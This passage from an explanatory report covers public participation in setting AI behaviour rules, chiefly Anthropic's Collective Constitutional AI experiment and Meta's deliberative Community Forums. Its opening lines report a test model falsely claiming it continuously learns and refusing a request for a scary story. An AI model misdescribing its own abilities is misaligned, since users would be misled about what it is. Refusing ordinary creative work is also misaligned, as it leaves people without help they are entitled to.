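- Asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve", which was false. The researchers linked the answer to a principle favouring signs of learning from mistakes, but the same constitution repeatedly calls for truthfulness.
- Asked for a very scary story, it refused, in line with the "least scary" principle. The participants who supported that principle may not have meant to rule out horror stories.
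- Asked about a principle against giving information without high confidence, it said that it agreed. It then warned that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence "could limit transparency", which is close to the opposite view. The researchers counted this as agreement.

The training method may have weakened the constitution's effect. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models and later called this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may have had little relevance to those prompts. For example, a model cannot learn much about accessibility from a grader's feedback if hardly any prompts involve it.

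### What reached released models

The experiment led to one documented change in a commercial product. Anthropic reported in *The Claude 3 Model Family*, its technical account of the models it released in March 2024, that it had added a principle from the Collective Constitutional AI research. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023.

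This change can be traced to the participants. The researchers had merged three submitted statements about disability into one public principle, and none of the 21 seed statements mentioned the subject. This is strong evidence that a process CIP helped to run affected the rules for a widely used model. Anthropic also credited the added principle with reducing stereotype bias in Claude 3. The 2023 experiment cannot confirm that on its own, because the researchers changed the whole constitution at once. Anthropic's account of the change does not explain why the company adopted this principle and not, for example, the public's emphasis on balanced information.

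There is no comparable evidence for the constitution that replaced the list in January 2026. Anthropic described it as a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have, and said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The company expects to keep consulting specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, but neither the acknowledgements nor the announcement mentions a public process.

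Amanda Askell and Jared Kaplan, who helped write the new constitution, certainly knew about the experiment, since Huang and colleagues had thanked them for their help with it. The constitution's writers may have drawn on its findings without saying so. But public input was easy to add to the old constitution because it was a list, and a new principle was just one more line. The new one is built around connected explanations, so it has no such obvious place for the results of a vote.

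Huang's move to Anthropic is a weaker link, because it came about six months after the release of Claude 3 and so cannot explain the disability principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile page, *Saffron Huang*, lists her as an adviser to CIP, so she has kept ties to both organisations.

Her team at Anthropic still collects people's views. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study, published in March 2026, about how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it. Anthropic says the team's research informs changes to Claude's behaviour. Users can influence the company this way, but in the study they described their experiences and did not vote on rules.

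### Whether the process was democratic

Huang and colleagues defend their method as a fair procedure. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about values may still accept principles if the process for choosing them gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. In their experiment, every participant had the same opportunity to propose statements and vote. They do not claim that the results represent the will of the American public.

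In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that publishing a constitution makes a company's intentions transparent without giving it democratic authority. Abiri writes that Anthropic had shown public participation was feasible, then produced a new constitution that didn't mention the experiment. Abiri wants public institutions to have authority over such principles.

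Abiri overstates the experiment's success by saying it showed that democratic input works, since nobody measured whether the model followed the public's principles. But the objection about authority doesn't depend on the test scores, because Anthropic was free to adopt one principle and leave out the rest, and a fair vote would not have changed that. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, raised the same issue about the 2026 constitution, leaving open whether outsiders who examine it will have real authority to amend it.

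The procedure also did not give everyone equal influence. Participants had no final vote on the 75 principles after the researchers had moderated, merged and reworded their statements. Some votes also counted for more than others. In the worked example above, one more person agreeing in the group of 200 would raise the score almost ten times as much as one more in the group of 800.

This weighting is meant to protect minorities from being outvoted, but it protects only those who vote alike across many statements. If everyone in the larger group supported a statement, 56 people in the smaller group could block it by disagreeing or passing. But if 100 objectors were spread evenly, with 10% of each group objecting, the score would be 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and the statement would pass. A minority that strongly objects to one rule could therefore fail to block it, even though a smaller minority concentrated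 in one Polis group could.

Selecting for consensus also leaves out the questions that most need a fair way to settle them. Participants voted on a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and on another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the groups, so the public constitution contains no position on the issue. It does contain principles that hardly anyone would oppose, such as favouring the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable".

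Huang and colleagues suggest that the high level of agreement shows public participation could rise above partisan divides. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. But they also note that people can support the same general principle and disagree about how to apply it. When OpenAI later asked people to rank specific answers, they disagreed with its rules most on topics such as political and sexual content.

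Huang and colleagues propose that future work show participants examples of a model's behaviour and let them discuss the hard cases. This would expose more of these disagreements and make consensus harder to reach. Someone would then have to decide what the model does when the public is divided, which in 2023 was left to the model and the company training it.

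## Meta's Community Forums and consultation by governments

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds its consultations around discussion. In its Community Forums, a sample of the public reads about a subject, debates it in small groups over a weekend, and answers the same survey before and afterwards. By contrast, the people who voted on Anthropic's principles did not talk to one another, nor did those who ranked answers for OpenAI.

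Meta dates the programme to 2022, when it ran a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries. It then held a forum on bullying in the metaverse, its virtual-reality worlds, with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped design the forums.

### How a deliberative poll works

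The Stanford lab's director, James Fishkin, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. An ordinary poll often asks people about things they have barely considered. A deliberative poll tries to find out what they would think if they had information and time to talk. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how this worked for the October 2023 forum on chatbots:

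1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would answer both surveys but skip the event.
2. Participants received briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked it.
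3. They met by video in groups of about ten. Software introduced the topics, managed the queue of speakers and nudged people who had said nothing.
4. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts who held competing views.
5. Participants answered the survey again, and Stanford published the results.

Of the people invited, 1,545 (39%) took part. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that they apply to each country's general population. That conclusion is too strong, because weighting cannot correct for differences in people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

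The discussions were also uneven. A reporter for Democracy Technologies who watched several groups saw some participants keep their cameras off and say nothing. Others didn't realise they could give up the rest of their 45-second turn, so the group sat in silence. Still, the reporter heard enough substantial discussion to think the format would last.

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

Chatbots can give more useful answers if they remember what a user has told them, but this means keeping personal information. The forum asked participants about several versions of this trade-off. The table shows the percentage in favour of two of these versions, before and after the discussions, and the percentage who thought AI had a positive impact.

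| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can view and delete the history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |

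The control group helps show how much of a change came from the event. American participants' average rating of the first proposal fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on a scale from 0 to 10. The control group's rating also fell, by about 0.37, though its members had discussed nothing. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference, a fall of about 0.6, to the forum.

They made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but in most cases it had no detectable effect. Chang and colleagues argue that it is also useful to know which opinions people still hold after a weekend of hearing counterarguments.

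Some changes are hard to predict from people's starting positions. German participants were initially the most opposed to letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, with an average rating of 3.77, but they moved 0.6 points towards allowing it relative to the control group.

### The 2024 forum on AI agents

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford consulted 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Participants considered 19 proposals about how much an agent should remember, how human it should seem and how far it should act without being asked.

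Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the results. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% after it. Fewer people agreed afterwards that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that AI helps people to be creative. Agreement that AI will make people feel less lonely fell, whereas in 2023 it had risen in all four countries, including by 10.6 points in Spain. The two forums covered different countries and somewhat different technology, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversal.

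Participants preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than accept a default or answer only once. They also wanted agents to tell them which tasks were complete.

A control group of about 1,000 people resembled the participants in demographics and attitudes to AI, which makes the comparison fair. However, the summary mostly gives the direction of each change, not its size relative to the control group.

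### What Meta says it changed

When Meta launched the forums, it promised in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) to publish a response to the results and explain any action it took. The one specific product change it has since named is mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta says the metaverse forum played "a direct role" in its decision to offer the tool.

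Its claims about AI are vaguer. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the chatbot forum with three effects:

- It guided features that tell people what an AI is doing, "such as user notifications".
- It informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory.
- It helped a team decide that AI agents should start with a more neutral style by default.

The third is a real design decision and fits the results, since making chatbots predictable and inoffensive by default was the most popular proposal on offensive content in every country. But Meta doesn't name the agents or say when the change took effect, so nobody outside the company can compare a product before and after the change.

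The memory claim is easier to investigate. According to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), the company began giving its assistant, Meta AI, a memory for details that users share in private chats in late 2024. Meta's help page says that users see a notice when the assistant saves something about them and can delete what it saved. This is close to the version of the proposal that had the most support in 2023. But OpenAI had started testing a similar memory for ChatGPT, with similar controls, in February 2024, so Meta might well have built the feature even if it had consulted no one.

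The company has also described the memory results too favourably. Broxmeyer, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote for Meta that the deliberations increased support for using past conversations, as long as people are informed. But support fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. It rose in Spain and the United States, but only the Spanish increase can be credited to the forum, because the American participants' average rating changed no more than the control group's.

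Meta reports findings from the later forums but no changes resulting from them. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls the results "a helpful perspective". A November 2025 forum asked 550 people in the United States and India about AI glasses and other wearables, including who should make the rules for them. Americans generally wanted individuals to decide, while Indians slightly preferred that the government set the rules for public places. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, the company's product teams receive briefings on the work.

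Follow-up has improved somewhat. In 2023 Meta did not commit in advance to how it would use the results, and Democracy Technologies found that some participants were unsure why they were being consulted. After the 2024 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to share the findings and Meta's response. Meta also agreed to publish more about how it used the results and to support independent research on the data.

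### Who chose the questions

Participants could choose questions for the experts but, unlike participants in CIP's wiki-surveys, could not add their own proposals. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and its AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Canning Malkin, who studies how citizens' assemblies choose their agendas, told Democracy Technologies that governments also limit what a process can achieve before anyone has picked the participants.

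Meta's criteria favour broad subjects that affect more than one product. This keeps the results useful for longer, but makes a forum unlikely to evaluate something Meta is about to release. Some important questions also never came up. For example, none of the 36 proposals in the control-group comparison addressed whether a company may use people's conversations with a chatbot to choose the advertisements they see, which Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start doing. A participant who wanted a chatbot to remember conversations for "the best user experience" had not thereby agreed to their use for advertising.

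A related worry is that the event made people like AI more. After the 2023 forum, which the Behavioural Insights Team says Meta sponsored, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 points higher in every country. The organisers presented the rise as a good sign. In *Navigating the Future of AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the results, Stanford's Alice Siu said the shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI and showed the value of informed discussion.

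Siu may be right, but Chang and colleagues compared the two groups only on the proposals, so they cannot show that the discussions caused this change. Many participants also tried a chatbot around the time of the forum, and some may simply have enjoyed it. In the United States, the share who had ever used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%.

The other results make it unlikely that the briefing was just promotion. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. Participants also turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, the most convenient rule for a company that wants to personalise its products.

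### CIP's part in the industry-wide forum

There is little sign that Siddarth influenced the forums Meta ran before 2025. The programme was already running when CIP began its public input work, and it used a method several decades older than either. However, Meta announced its chatbot forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) in June 2023, a month after OpenAI's grants. Siu and Huang also belonged to the same discussion group that year. Ideas may have passed between them, but the evidence points to parallel development.

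The link is firmer for a later forum that Stanford organised for several companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* described the participating companies, Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, as a group "advised by the Collective Intelligence Project". Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined later. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do.

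CIP made a limited contribution to the forum, working jointly on a process that Stanford led. It was one of several organisations that checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says that it also developed a round of its Global Dialogues with the forum to ask how far people would trust agents and what trade-offs they would accept. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names Stanford and the other companies but not CIP.

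Participants were comfortable with agents that handle repetitive, low-risk tasks and wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also thought an agent should ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them from location or language.

None of the companies has attributed a product change to these findings. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said they underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company. Stanford had told companies that the forum would help with "product market fit" as well as trust and industry standards. Market research can improve products, but a company that consults people for that purpose will tend to ask what they want to use rather than what it should be forbidden to build.

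### Taiwan and the United Kingdom

Governments, unlike nonprofits, can turn public input into law. Taiwan comes closest to an example. Its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, was a partner in one of CIP's 2023 alignment assemblies. In March 2024 the ministry held a deliberative poll on using AI to protect the integrity of information online, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists among its own projects. About 450 people, invited by text message, discussed what large platforms should do about false and AI-generated content.

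That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires online advertising platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement and to disclose when one uses a deepfake. Tang has presented the poll as a step towards this law. The poll probably helped to show that the public would accept firm rules, but online scams were already a major political issue and the legislature might have acted without it. CIP's share of the credit is smaller still, because the poll used Stanford's method. The law also governs advertising platforms, not the behaviour of AI models.

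The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce named CIP as a partner in September 2023. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, where Siddarth and Huang set up their programme of public input on which risks to test for. The institute can examine models and publish what it finds, but it has no power to regulate companies. Public input could therefore change which tests it runs without obliging developers to do anything.

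### What the law requires

Neither of the best-known laws on advanced AI requires developers to ask the public how their models should behave. The European Union's AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct and mentions involving affected people in design as something those codes might cover. For its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, the EU consulted nearly 1,000 participants, most of them from companies, universities and civil society groups. But the EU was seeking advice on its own rules, and developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

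California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also requires the state to set up a way for the public to report such incidents. People can therefore report grave dangers to the state instead of using the company's feedback form, but not everyday complaints about a chatbot's answers.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. It recommends that organisations collect feedback from people outside the development team and take it into account.

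### Being consulted and being in control

Researchers who have studied the companies find that public participation remains marginal. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts for *Going Public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs. Many saw participation as good for society but described it as expensive and scattered across separate teams, and companies had little incentive to be open about it. Fernando Delgado and colleagues, in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), found that most projects presented as participatory only consulted people, while designers kept control of the important decisions.

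Both studies predate most of the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Those programmes have made consultation more common at large companies but have done much less to share control. Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratic AI Is Possible* (2025), call Meta's forums and Collective Constitutional AI promising first steps. They propose judging such efforts by how much decision-making power passes from the company to a democratic process. At the lower levels, the public informs the company's decisions, while at the higher levels, the public makes binding decisions through that process and can eventually choose which questions to take up.

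By this standard, a company does not move up the scale by using a larger sample or holding a better discussion. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* cites Anthropic's public constitution and the Stanford forums in its case for wider participation, but the public did not govern in any of them. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum had no more power than respondents to OpenAI's survey two years later, although the forum was more thoughtful.

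Companies have reasons to keep the final say. They are legally responsible for their products, while a few hundred volunteers are accountable to nobody and may never be affected by a bad rule. Participants also see only a summary of the technical constraints. These are stronger arguments against letting a forum design a product than against letting it settle a narrow question of values, such as whether a chatbot may store conversations without telling the user.

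Meta has already given up control of some narrow decisions. Its Oversight Board, a panel that has included human rights lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister, can overrule the company on whether to remove particular posts, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. An irrevocable trust funds the board, so Meta cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking the money back. The board's members are not a sample of the public, and on wider questions they can only make recommendations. In 2023 Meta rejected their recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had threatened his opponents with violence.
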